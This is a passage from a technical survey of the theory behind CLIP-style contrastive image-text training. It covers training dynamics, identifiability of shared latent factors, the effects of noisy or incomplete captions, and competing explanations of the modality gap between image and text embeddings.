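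They also proved a result about unpaired images and captions. Their method trains encoders on a small paired set, computes the similarity of every unpaired image with every unpaired caption, and treats the most similar combinations as new pairs. If the paired set is large enough, this step finds every true pair with high probability, and the error then shrinks with the size of the unpaired collection as it would if the collection had come paired. The proof assumes that the encoders are linear and that each image has exactly one true caption in the collection. In a test with small nonlinear networks, again on digits and clothing, training on 500 known pairs and 59,000 unpaired images of each kind gave higher accuracy than training on the 500 pairs alone.

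The weights $1-P_{ii}$ and $P_{ij}$ apply to any encoder trained by gradient descent, because they come from differentiating the loss with respect to the similarities. The analysis in terms of singular vectors depends on the encoders being linear. A deep network's internal features change as it trains, so there is no fixed table of features to decompose.

### How negatives balance the learned directions

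In the example with fixed weights, the unequal strengths of the learned directions come from the data. Ren and Li (2023) proved in *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning* that InfoNCE's changing weights can even out these strengths.

Ren and Li compared a contrastive loss with one that only rewards the similarity of true pairs. In their data model, each hidden number is positive or negative and can stand for the presence or absence of an object. One matrix turns these numbers into image features and another turns them into text features, and each modality adds its own noise. Some objects affect the features more strongly than others. The encoders are linear, with outputs divided by their average length.

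Contrastive training starts at a very high temperature. All mismatched pairs then have nearly equal weight and their effects average out, so only the true pairs matter. At random initialisation, the image and text encoders give each object unrelated directions. The true pairs rotate the two directions towards each other until they coincide. They also suppress the noise, which is unrelated across modalities. The learned directions for objects with stronger traces grow faster. For *D* input features, the squared strength of the strongest learned direction can reach about √*D* times that of the weakest. Once the image and text directions coincide, the true pairs no longer affect the relative strengths, and the imbalance remains.

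Ren and Li then lower the temperature to 1, and the negatives start to matter. Let $u_p$ be object *p*'s share of the total squared strength $\sum_q\kappa_q^2$, and let $\sigma_p$ be the strength of its trace in the data. Without noise and with infinitely wide encoders,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\kappa_p^2\;\propto\;-\sigma_p^2\Big(\tanh u_p-\sum_q u_q\tanh u_q\Big)$$

Directions above the weighted average shrink and those below it grow. With two objects of equal σ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger shrinks at a relative rate of 0.06 and the smaller grows at 0.55, in the same units. If the dog direction dominates, for example, a dog photo is almost as similar to every other dog caption as to its own. Those captions then get the most weight as negatives, so the encoders can lower the loss by shrinking the dog direction and enlarging the directions that distinguish dog pictures from one another.

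The theorem covers noisy data and encoders of finite width, given small steps and enough fresh samples at each step. Contrastive training ends with aligned image and text vectors and with all the directions at about equal strength. On some data, training with true pairs alone also aligns the two modalities but puts nearly all the strength into one direction. This is an extreme case of dimension collapse, in which learned vectors concentrate in fewer dimensions than the space has. Negatives are not always needed to prevent collapse, because training with true pairs alone learns all the directions at the same pace if every object leaves an equally strong trace.

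In Ren and Li's simulations, training with either loss soon separated true pairs from mismatches almost perfectly, but only the contrastive loss equalised the directions. The same two stages appeared when they kept the temperature constant. They also trained three-layer networks on top of frozen image and text encoders, using captioned photographs from the MSCOCO dataset. Alignment was nearly complete early on, while balance and zero-shot accuracy rose gradually. This fits the theory, but it does not show that better balance caused the higher accuracy.

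The temperature in this analysis never goes below 1, whereas CLIP's ends at 0.01. The prediction that image and text directions coincide may therefore not hold for CLIP, because Mager and colleagues found that InfoNCE creates a modality gap at low temperatures.

### When captions help the signal outrun the noise

For linear encoders, Nakada and colleagues compared image-text training with image-only training, which pairs two altered copies of a picture. When the alteration hides a random half of the features, their bound for image-only training contains an error term that more images do not remove, because hiding features destroys part of the signal. This does not prove that image-only training has a larger error, because they compared upper bounds rather than the errors themselves.

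Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, proved an actual difference in error between image-text and image-only training for nonlinear encoders. Each encoder has one layer of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each image is made of a signal, which is a fixed vector **μ** multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and random noise unrelated to the label. Captions have the same form, with their own signal vector and independent noise. In image-only training, the altered copy of an image keeps the signal and almost all of the noise, so an encoder can match the copy to the original using either one.

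A neuron's weights can align with the signal, which is useful on new images, or with the noise of particular training images, which amounts to memorising them. Both alignments start small and grow exponentially in the first stage of training. In the second stage, the loss falls towards zero, and whichever alignment was larger at the end of the first stage stays larger.

Captions speed up the signal because each encoder learns from the other's output. Let *a* be an image neuron's response to the image signal and *b* the response of the corresponding text neuron to the text signal. If the text signal is *C* times as strong, then early in training, for some constant *c*,

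$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx c\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\approx c\,C^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2\,a$$

Both responses then grow at the rate $c\,C\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so a text signal three times as strong triples the growth rate of the image signal as well. The noise still grows, because each image always appears with the same caption and the two encoders can memorise their noise together. But it grows more slowly than the signal, and the shrinking gradients of the second stage then keep it small.

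The theorem requires *C* to be at least 2.66. Both kinds of training reach an arbitrarily small training loss. On new images with a somewhat different signal, the error of a classifier built on the image vectors tends to zero after training with captions but stays at a constant level after image-only training.

The synthetic experiment used 100 training examples, 2,000 noise features and *C* = 3. For these values, the growth rates in the proof are at least 1.8 for the signal and at most 1.06 for the noise. If the text signal were no stronger than the image signal, the lower bound for the signal would be 0.6, and the proof would guarantee nothing. Accuracy on new images approached 100% with captions and stayed near chance (50%) without them. The advantage in this model therefore comes from captions that are cleaner than the images, and a web caption such as "Sunday afternoon" would not provide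 it.

Two other choices favour the result. First, the negatives never share the true pair's label. Ensuring this requires knowing the labels, and CLIP's batches contain many negatives that do share the true pair's label. Second, another experiment used handwritten digits whose colours are misleading at test time. Accuracy was 82.1% with text and 12.7% without, but the "text" was an error-free code for each image's digit and colour, so the experiment compared image-only training with something close to training on labels.

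### Nonlinear encoders, attention and mean-field limits

In 2022, Tian's *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* noted that theory still focused on linear models, although practice relied on deep nonlinear ones. In 2025, *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* still described the usual data models and linear encoders as not "close to the actual practice of CLIP".

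The most detailed proof for two nonlinear encoders, from the same year, is in *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. They trained two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks together on data in which each image contains a few of many possible features. They replaced InfoNCE with the spectral loss, which rewards the similarity of true pairs and penalises the squared similarity of mismatched pairs. Most captions in the model are flawed. They may omit a feature of the image or mention something that merely tends to accompany it, such as the price in an advertisement for a car. They proved that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, but that single neurons then respond to both the real feature and its companion, so zero-shot classification fails on images from a shifted distribution. If a captioning model trained on a smaller set of accurate pairs rewrites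 the captions, and a filter keeps the better version of each caption, the neurons separate the features and classification succeeds.

Nakada and colleagues' linear result on wrong captions depends on the assumption that a wrong caption is unrelated to its image, so the errors average out as data accumulate. But in Sun and colleagues' model, the errors recur with the same feature, so more data of the same kind reinforces them.

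Transformers, the networks behind most current encoders, add attention, which lets each part of an input draw on the other parts. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses InfoNCE training of one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. Neurons first grow along all real features, then some specialise in a single feature, and finally the weights settle. Rare features end up weaker, in proportion to their frequency, and fewer neurons specialise in them. With 100 features of equal frequency, the proof guarantees that about 1 neuron in 100 specialises in any given feature. If the most common feature is twice as frequent as the rarest, the guaranteed share falls to 1 in 100 million.

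Negatives do not correct the imbalance in this model, so Ren and Li's balancing result does not extend to every kind of inequality between features. But Liao and colleagues proved that temporarily switching off the smallest neurons during training strengthens rare features. Doing so raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3% on a version of the CIFAR-10 images in which the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. Their model has a single encoder, and both halves of a pair come from the same kind of data, so it describes image-only training better than it describes CLIP.

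Mean-field analysis handles nonlinearity differently, by letting the size of the network or the data go to infinity and following the distribution of the weights instead of each weight. *Training Dynamics of Nonlinear Contrastive Learning Model in the High Dimensional Limit* (2024) derives an exact equation for that distribution in a one-layer network that compares two noisy copies of the same input. Stuart and Wolf cite only one other mean-field analysis of contrastive training, from 2023.

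None of these proofs covers two transformers trained together with InfoNCE, and models with one or two layers cannot explain the order in which the layers of a deep encoder align. Some recent theory leaves out the encoders. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) fixes the image vectors, lets the text vectors take any value, and proves that at the optimum the vector for a broad concept points towards the average of the images under it, measured from the average of all images. The evidence for transformers on both sides comes from experiments such as those in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), which trains small models with CLIP's loss and reduces some of them to their attention layers to make the training easier to follow.

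## Which information the two encoders come to share

Proofs about simplified encoders usually treat one part of an image as signal and the rest as noise, but the division is less clear in real image-text pairs. A photograph of a teapot records its shape, its colour, the lighting and the camera's noise, while the caption may mention only the shape. Identifiability theory assumes that hidden factors like these generate both the image and the caption, and studies which of them one could work out from the trained vectors.

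The usual goal is block-identifiability. Let *c* be the list of factors that an image *x* shares with its caption. An image encoder *f* block-identifies *c* if

$$f(x)=h(c)\quad\text{for some invertible function } h$$

The vector keeps all the information about the shared factors *c*, because *h* is invertible. It depends only on *c*, so it contains nothing about the image's private factors except what *c* implies about them. Training recovers the shared factors only as a group, since *h* may mix shape and position in every coordinate.

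### A theorem for images and captions

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved a result of this kind for two different types of data. In their model, some factors, called content (*c*), are identical for both halves of a pair. Others, called style (*s*), affect both halves but may change to a different value *s̃* in the caption. The image and the caption also have private factors, $m_x$ and $m_y$. Two functions *a* and *b* then produce the pair:

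$$x=a(c,s,m_x),\qquad y=b(c,\tilde{s},m_y)$$

Both functions are smooth and invertible, so each image and each caption exactly determines all of its own factors. All factors are continuous. The private factors are independent of everything else, but content may influence style. Every style factor has some chance of differing between an image and its caption.

The theorem replaces InfoNCE with a loss that resembles its limit for infinitely many negatives:

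$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(y)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(f(x))+H(g(y))\big)$$

Here *f* and *g* are the encoders, whose output vectors lie in a unit cube with one dimension for each content factor. *H* is the entropy, which is highest when the vectors are spread evenly over the cube. Daunhawer and colleagues concluded that any smooth encoders that minimise this loss block-identify the content.

The proof starts from the fact that the loss cannot be negative, because entropy on such a cube is at most zero. Encoders that extract the content and spread it evenly reach zero, so every minimiser must give partners identical vectors and spread them evenly. If the image vector depended on camera noise, changing the noise would change the image vector but not the caption's vector, because the caption is independent of the noise. Partners would then have different vectors, which contradicts the zero loss.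 The vectors cannot depend on style for a similar reason, since style can change in the caption alone. They therefore depend only on content and fill the cube evenly, and the last step of the proof is to infer from this that the map from content to vectors is invertible.

The last inference is wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. It has two content factors, $u_1$ and $u_2$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pair is mapped to a point in a disc, where $\sqrt{u_1}$ is the distance from the centre and $u_2$ sets the angle, which goes round twice as $u_2$ goes from 0 to 1. The points cover the disc evenly, and a smooth reshaping turns the disc into a square. If both encoders apply this map, the loss is zero, yet $u_2=0.2$ and $u_2=0.7$ with the same $u_1$ give the same vector. Cai and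 colleagues claimed full recovery in an earlier version of the paper but now claim only local recovery, which means that around almost every value of the content, small changes give different vectors, but two quite different contents may share the same vector. The argument that style and private factors drop out still holds.

### Tests on simulated data and rendered scenes

Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders with InfoNCE on simulated data in which style factors changed with probability 0.75. They then tried to predict each group of factors from the vectors and scored the predictions with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

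| Dependence between factors | Content | Style | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Content influences style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Style can be guessed from content, so the score of 0.87 does not mean that the encoders extract style from the data. To check, the researchers trained for longer and then shuffled the content at test time to break the link between content and style. The score for style fell to 0.03. With dependence within groups, it stayed at 0.39 or higher. The researchers attribute this to correlated content factors needing fewer dimensions, which leaves room for style.

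Their image-text test used computer-rendered scenes. Each caption stated the object's shape (one of seven) and position (one of nine), and named its colour using one of three randomly chosen palettes. Once the vectors had three or four dimensions, shape and position were easy to predict from them, and the encoders mostly discarded image-only factors such as the object's rotation. However, the vectors also kept two kinds of information that the theorem excludes. In a version where colour was independent of position, the vectors encoded colour as soon as they had more than four dimensions. The text vectors also revealed which of five sentence templates the caption used, with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

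Daunhawer and colleagues attribute the second failure to discrete factors, and the entropy term may explain why. Seven shapes and nine positions make only 63 combinations, so vectors that depended on nothing else would occupy 63 points. An encoder can increase the entropy by also spreading the vectors out according to the template. A spare dimension has the same effect, because the encoder needs additional information to fill it.

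### When captions name shape but never colour

Suppose the images show red and blue teapots and cows, all equally common, and the captions say only "a teapot" or "a cow". Let **r** and **b** be the vectors of a red and a blue teapot, and **t** the vector of their common caption. The average squared distance between image and caption is then

$$\tfrac12\lVert \mathbf r-\mathbf t\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert \mathbf b-\mathbf t\rVert^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14\lVert \mathbf r-\mathbf b\rVert^2$$

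Perfect alignment therefore requires **r** = **b**, and colour disappears from the image vectors.

InfoNCE does not require an image and its caption to have the same embedding, so image embeddings can retain colour even if the captions never mention it. For example, the teapot caption could be at (1, 0) and the cow caption at (−1, 0), with images of red and blue teapots at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and images of red and blue cows at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Every image then has a similarity of 0.6 with its own caption and −0.6 with the other, so the loss approaches its minimum as the temperature falls. The second coordinate records colour perfectly. A classifier trained on labelled images could use it, but zero-shot classification could not, because the text encoder was not trained on any colour words.

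Cai and colleagues ran an experiment with similar rendered scenes. When the captions gave only the object's shape, shape was the only factor that could be predicted from the image vectors. When the captions also gave its position, colour became partly predictable, because position and colour were linked in the data. Predictions based on such a link are wrong for objects that don't follow it. For example, if 90% of teapots were red, a classifier given only the shape would label every teapot red, which would be right 90% of the time but wrong for every blue teapot.

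### Omitted and wrong details

Cai and colleagues' theorem covers captions that always omit some factors and sometimes get others wrong, however the factors depend on one another. At the optimum of the loss, the vectors depend only on the factors that captions always state correctly. In a simulation with ten independent factors, the captions omitted two and corrupted two others with probability 0.75. The scores were at least 0.95 for the six factors that were always stated correctly and at most 0.01 for the four that were omitted or corrupted.

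Taken literally, the theorem implies that one wrong colour word in a thousand removes colour from the shared information as completely as never mentioning it. This result depends on requiring perfect alignment, and it does not carry over to InfoNCE. If captions name the right one of two equally common colours 90% of the time, the right word occurs with an image 1.8 times as often as it would by chance, and the wrong word 0.2 times as often, so the ideal InfoNCE score still distinguishes the colours. In Nakada and colleagues' linear model, wrong captions likewise slow learning without erasing a factor. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss and InfoNCE need not have the same minimisers. In their simulation, the vectors also had only as many dimensions as there were unaffected factors, which left no room for the rest.

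In another simulation, the researchers trained a classifier on the image vectors and then changed the distribution of two factors that had no direct role in the label. Suitably chosen omissions or errors in the captions improved accuracy after the change, but richer captions gave better predictions when the distribution stayed the same.

### How many dimensions the shared factors need

Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem requires a number of dimensions that depends on how many factors images share with their captions, which nobody knows for web data. Yu Gui, Cong Ma and Zongming Ma removed this requirement in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*. They assume that some pair of encoders can align all partners perfectly while keeping all the shared information, and that the temperature is learned during training. At the optimum, the temperature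 tends to zero and the vectors have the same intrinsic dimension as the shared factors. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a point, so a flat sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it sits in three-dimensional space. As the temperature falls, any mismatch between partners raises the loss more, so the encoders leave spare dimensions unused.

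However, the formal definition of intrinsic dimension is flawed because it allows any measurable function, including one that interleaves the digits of two numbers, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Under this definition one coordinate is always enough, so the theorem as stated does not distinguish two shared factors from five.

The simulations support the intended claim better. When there were five shared factors, the estimated dimension of the vectors levelled off near five, no matter how many dimensions were available. In another test, the encoders were too simple to align the pairs, and the vectors of true partners ended up at right angles, but the estimated dimension was still correct.

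For real images, the researchers trained small networks on features from a frozen CLIP model, using 8,000 pairs. The estimated dimension levelled off at about 8 for ImageNetV2 photographs paired with their class names, and at about 9 for captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Larger networks and more pairs might well reveal more shared factors, so these figures are not estimates of how many dimensions CLIP itself uses.

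### Partial sharing and private content

With three or more kinds of data, a factor may be shared by only some of them. For example, inflammation may show up in a brain scan and a blood test but not in a genetic test. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, May 2026) proves that the factors shared by each subset of the kinds of data can be recovered as a block. The theorem allows observations, such as images, that have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors. It assumes that private factors never influence shared ones.

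Under further conditions, the method recovers each factor separately, including the private ones. One condition is that each kind of data shares nothing with at least one other kind. Images and captions cannot meet this condition if they are the only two kinds and have something in common. The method is also generative, meaning it learns to produce the data, so the theorem does not show that contrastive training would recover these factors.

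In *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) keep the private content instead of discarding it. Small networks split each vector from a frozen encoder into a shared and a private part. A contrastive loss pulls the shared parts of a pair towards their average. A decoder then reconstructs the original vector from that average and the private part, which learns to supply whatever the average lacks. The formal guarantee covers only the shared part, at the optimum of an idealised loss. Its proof follows that of Daunhawer and colleagues, and the double-winding map is a counterexample here too, so the proof establishes local recovery at most.

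The private part has no guarantee, and in tests it retained some shared information. When the images were grey and the captions named colour, the colour could be identified from the private text vectors with 100% accuracy. But with 64 dimensions, the texture, which images and captions shared, could also be identified from them with up to 46% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. With competing methods, the accuracy for texture was over 90%.

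Vo and colleagues also tested retrieval after adding captions with one word replaced at random. With their shared vectors, an altered caption ranked first for 9.5% of images, compared with 30.1% for a CLIP model with retrained final layers. But on the original captions, CLIP found a correct one more often (58.6% against 50.7%). InfoNCE has a similar guarantee for two kinds of data, so the theorem does not explain the difference in robustness.

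### Real captions

The theorems give each factor a fixed role, but one web caption mentions colour and the next does not. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, for 146 visual concepts. On average, a given colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, a given object in 1.63%, and a given image-processing effect in 0.0118%. These figures count all captions, including those of images without the concept, so they do not measure how often captions omit something visible. (This imbalance of information between images and captions is also a proposed cause of the modality gap.)

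They then tested two CLIP-style models trained on these captions, using up to 200 photographs per concept. Both models recognised animals and objects better than emotions and character traits, which captions rarely mention. This fits the idea that encoders learn what captions describe. But emotions and traits are also harder to see, so the result could have either cause.

A caption such as "Sunday afternoon" violates the assumptions more seriously, because it describes nothing visible. With enough captions like this, no factor is stated correctly in every caption, and the theorems do not guarantee that any factor is recovered. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy shows that contrastive training learns from factors that captions only sometimes mention. Unlike the exact recovery theorems, pointwise mutual information can account for this.

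### From the exact optimum to a finite sample

Even if the assumptions held, the theorems would only describe encoders that exactly minimise the loss averaged over all possible pairs. The proof can exclude camera noise from the shared information because the same content occurs with every possible noise pattern. In a finite training set, each photograph has its own noise, so flexible encoders could memorise which text goes with which noise pattern and reach as low a training loss as encoders that use the content.

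The theorems also cover only encoders that reach the optimum, a loss of exactly zero. They give no limit on how much colour or noise the vectors may contain when the loss is 0.01, and they do not specify how many pairs training needs. Daunhawer and colleagues' main simulation had only 15 hidden factors behind each observation, and training used 300,000 batches of 6,144 pairs, or about 1.8 billion pairs in all. Gui, Ma and Ma leave the behaviour of InfoNCE on finite samples to future work. Other theorists have replaced exact recovery with approximate sufficiency, which measures how much information about the caption an encoder loses and can be related to error on later tasks.

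## Why image and text embeddings remain apart

Many of the theorems so far describe an optimum at which an image and its caption have the same vector. Trained models instead have a modality gap, meaning that their image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so even an accurate caption is far from its image. Researchers have attributed the gap to the random starting weights, the loss, the temperature and the captions, and some of their proofs appear to contradict one another.

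### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, but it can understate how far images are from their own captions. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with InfoNCE on captioned photographs from MSCOCO. The two averages were 0.47 apart, while a typical photograph was 1.15 from its caption. These distances would be equal if every photograph differed from its caption by the same shift. The shift between the averages accounts for only about a sixth of the average squared distance between a photograph and its caption.

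*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) measures the gap as the angle between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, regardless of their lengths. For two of OpenAI's CLIP models, this angle is between 71 and 78 degrees, depending on the model and dataset.

Other researchers train a linear classifier to tell image vectors from text vectors. An accuracy of 50% means the modalities are thoroughly mixed, while 100% means a plane separates them completely, however narrow the space between them.

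### The same loss with and without a gap

A short calculation shows why InfoNCE tolerates a gap. Start with perfectly matched unit vectors, so that image *i* and caption *i* share the vector **w**ᵢ. Shrink every vector by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then add a new coordinate that is positive for images and negative for captions:

$$u_i=\big(\lambda w_i,\;\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\big),\qquad v_i=\big(\lambda w_i,\;-\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\big)$$

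The new vectors also have length one, and their similarities are

$$u_i\cdot v_j=\lambda^2\,(w_i\cdot w_j)-(1-\lambda^2)$$

Separating the vectors multiplies every similarity between an image and a caption by λ² and then subtracts the same constant from each. The constant cancels in the softmax, and multiplying the temperature by λ² offsets the scaling, so the separated vectors have exactly the same InfoNCE loss at temperature λ²τ as the matched vectors have at temperature τ. Setting λ² = ½ gives the arrangement by Bangachev and colleagues in which partners are at right angles.

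With λ = 0.8, the new coordinates are 0.6 and −0.6. The similarity between an image and its own caption falls from 1 to 0.28, and the similarity between an image and an unrelated caption falls from 0 to −0.36. The new loss at a temperature of 0.01 equals the original loss at a temperature of about 0.0156. However, two photographs of unrelated subjects now have a similarity of 0.36, so they are closer to each other than either is to its own caption.

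The gap leaves the loss unchanged only if the temperature can fall. At a fixed temperature, the gap raises the loss because it shrinks the differences between similarities. The construction also requires a coordinate that does not encode the content of the images and captions.

The gap does not lower the InfoNCE loss either. If images and captions both get the coordinate +0.6, all the similarities between them shrink by the same factor and *rise* by a constant. The loss is the same as before, but all the vectors now lie in one cluster, with no gap. The value of the loss therefore can't explain why trained models have two clusters instead of one.

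### Two clusters before training starts

*Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022), which first described the gap, attributed it to the networks' initial random weights. According to Mager and colleagues' summary of the paper, an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and networks with different random weights have different cones. Images and captions therefore start apart, and contrastive training fails to bring them together.

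In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) worked out how training could preserve this initial separation. They first checked that the separation exists before training by running 5,000 images and texts through CLIP's networks with 50 different sets of random weights. The distance between the image and text clusters was much larger than the distances within them.

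This analysis treats the embeddings as vectors that can move freely. For caption *i*, let $S_i$ be the sum of the softmax probabilities that all the images in the batch assign to it. These sums average 1. A caption slightly nearer to the image cluster than the other captions gets a little more probability from every image, so its sum exceeds 1 and the gradient pushes it away from the images. A caption slightly farther away has a sum below 1, and the gradient pulls it closer. The captions therefore move towards a common position along the direction of the gap, as do the images, and each cluster becomes flat in that direction.

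Suppose that every image now has the coordinate *a* along this direction and every caption has the coordinate *b*. A gradient step changes the coordinate of caption *i* in proportion to

$$(a-b)\,\frac{1-S_i}{2}$$

Once the model assigns nearly all of each image's probability to its own caption, every $S_i$ is close to 1 and this change is close to zero. The vectors keep aligning in all other directions, but the gap stays the same. This produces the arrangement in the worked example, where every image vector differs from its caption's vector only by the same offset.

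The proof assumes that the sums stay equal to 1 from some point onwards. In a simulation with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions, they approached 1 as training went on. This may not happen at every temperature, and in other simulations the gap closed when the temperature was 1 or higher. The theory also leaves out the encoders, whose shared weights keep the vectors from moving independently.

### Whether the optimum has a gap

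Yi and colleagues studied where training would end if it reached the lowest possible loss, with the temperature fixed and the number of pairs going to infinity. If the encoders can produce any vectors, the loss is lowest only when each image has the same embedding as its text and the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, as in Wang and Isola's analysis of a single encoder. The gap between image and text embeddings is then zero.

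Yi and colleagues next assume that the embeddings of each modality form a cone-shaped cluster of fixed width that extends in every dimension. They prove, only for the pair at the centres of the two clusters, that the loss is lowest when the centres coincide. They conclude that cones do not cause the gap and, since the result holds for any temperature, that temperature has no direct effect on it.

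This theorem is compatible with Chowers and colleagues' account. In a cone of this kind, the vectors vary along the direction of the gap, so an image and its matching text can agree or disagree in that coordinate, and closing the gap lowers the loss. In their analysis, the first stage of training removes this variation, so closing the gap no longer lowers the loss.

Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to dimension collapse and found signs of it in a CLIP model applied to MSCOCO. After they subtracted the averages, some dimensions had essentially no variation, and fewer than ten each accounted for more than 1% of the variance. The image and text vectors occupied different subspaces that overlapped in an estimated 212 dimensions.

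In their main theorem, image and text embeddings lie in different hyperplanes, which are flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The theorem assumes that the smallest angle allowed between the hyperplanes is above zero, and states that the best angle between the two centres equals this smallest angle. The theorem as stated is false even under this assumption, because two hyperplanes share many directions, and centres close to the same shared direction are close to each other.

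The supposed optimum does not always have the lowest loss. For example, suppose two planes in three-dimensional space cross at 60 degrees, and the temperature and the parameter for cluster width are both 1. At the supposed optimum, the centres are 60 degrees apart, and the paper's formula gives a loss of −0.47. (The loss is negative because the formula subtracts a term that grows with the number of pairs.) The loss falls to −0.82 if each centre is 5 degrees from the line where the planes cross and both are near the same end of it, which puts them only 5 degrees apart. Collapse into different hyperplanes therefore allows a gap but does not make one optimal.

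Chowers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation, arguing that dimension collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. A gap persisted through training when both clusters started with equal variation in every dimension. When each cluster started as a line with no variation in the direction of the gap, training introduced variation in that direction and aligned the pairs perfectly. These simulations concern collapse at the start of training, whereas Yi and colleagues measured it at the end. In the simulations that kept a gap, the final vectors did leave one direction unused, that of the gap, so the two groups disagree more about the cause than about the outcome.

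### When separation is unavoidable

Bangachev and colleagues proved that a gap has to exist in some arrangements with zero loss. If every true pair has a positive similarity, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least *d* + 2 pairs in *d* dimensions, then some plane through the origin has all the images on one side and all but at most *d* of the captions on the other. With SigLIP 2's roughly 10 billion pairs and 1,000 dimensions, at most about 1,000 captions could be on the same side as the images.

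The proof starts with any *d* + 1 images and a caption that belongs to none of them. The caption's similarity to each of these images is negative, so the opposite vector has a positive similarity to all of them. By Helly's theorem, a classical result about overlapping convex sets, a single direction **h** therefore has a positive similarity to every image.

The vector **h** can be a weighted sum of the image vectors with no negative weights. By Carathéodory's theorem, such a sum needs at most *d* of the images. Any caption that belongs to none of those images has a negative similarity to each of them, and therefore to **h**. The plane at right angles to **h** separates the modalities.

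The gap depends mostly on the assumption about signs. In *d* dimensions, at most *d* + 1 vectors can all have negative similarities to one another, so if partners coincided, there could be at most *d* + 1 pairs. If mismatched pairs could have similarities of up to, say, 0.3, partners could coincide for far more pairs, and no gap would be necessary.

Bangachev and colleagues found that a plane perfectly separated images from texts in all eight SigLIP models they tested on ImageNet. The theorem does not imply this result, because the models do not meet its condition that every true pair has a positive similarity and every mismatch a negative one. In one of the largest models, the average similarity is 0.138 for true pairs and −0.002 for mismatches, but at least 5% of the mismatches have a positive similarity.

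The table compares the assumptions behind the results, leaving out the hyperplane theorem.

| Result | Temperature | Assumptions about the vectors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, no constraint | Fixed | Any vectors, infinitely many pairs | No gap at the lowest loss |
| Yi and colleagues, cones | Fixed | Clusters of fixed width in all dimensions; only the central pair counts | No gap at the lowest loss |
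| Chowers and colleagues | Fixed | Vectors start in two tight clusters, and the softmax sums reach 1 | Training keeps the gap |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Can fall towards zero | Similarities positive for all partners and negative for all mismatches | Almost complete separation |

These results can all hold because a gap can be suboptimal and still add almost nothing to the loss. In the worked example, with the temperature fixed at 0.01, a mismatched pair whose similarity was 0.5 before the gap opened contributes about e⁻⁵⁰ to the loss without the gap and e⁻³² with it. The arrangement without the gap has the lower loss, as Yi and colleagues' first theorem requires, but the difference is far too small for gradient descent to act on.

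### A controlled test of temperature

If different starting weights were the only cause of the gap, encoders with identical starting weights would not develop one. Mager and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They made two altered versions of each picture, with random rotation, cropping and noise, and gave each version to its own small transformer. The two transformers started with the same weights but could then change independently. Both "modalities" were pictures of the same kind, so differences between images and language could not cause a gap. They repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

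At a temperature of 0.01, the average vectors of the two encoders ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always correctly identified which encoder had produced a vector. The distance fell to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and changed little at higher temperatures. The classifier's accuracy dropped steeply to about 50% at around the same temperature. A gap can therefore form without different starting cones, and its size depends strongly on temperature.

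Mager and colleagues explain this by the cost of mistakes. At a low temperature, the loss for an image is close to

$$\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At a low temperature τ, the loss for an image is close to zero if its own caption is clearly the most similar one. Suppose the encoders make an unavoidable mistake, giving an image a similarity of 0.50 to its own caption and 0.60 to a wrong one. At τ = 0.01, the loss for this image is about 10. Halving all differences between similarities reduces it to about 5. For an image matched correctly by the same margin, halving the differences raises the loss only from about 0.00005 to 0.007. Narrowing the range of similarities therefore lowers the average loss even when mistakes are fairly rare.

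This explains the narrow range better than it explains the gap, because one tight cluster shared by both encoders would have the same effect. It does suggest why Chowers and colleagues got a different result with free vectors, which stayed together at every temperature if they started together. Free vectors can match every training pair, so there are no unavoidable mistakes whose loss could be reduced. Wrong captions may cause unavoidable mistakes, as weak encoders do. According to Mager and colleagues, Liang and colleagues found that moving the modalities together raised the loss at low temperatures, but only when some pairs were mismatched.

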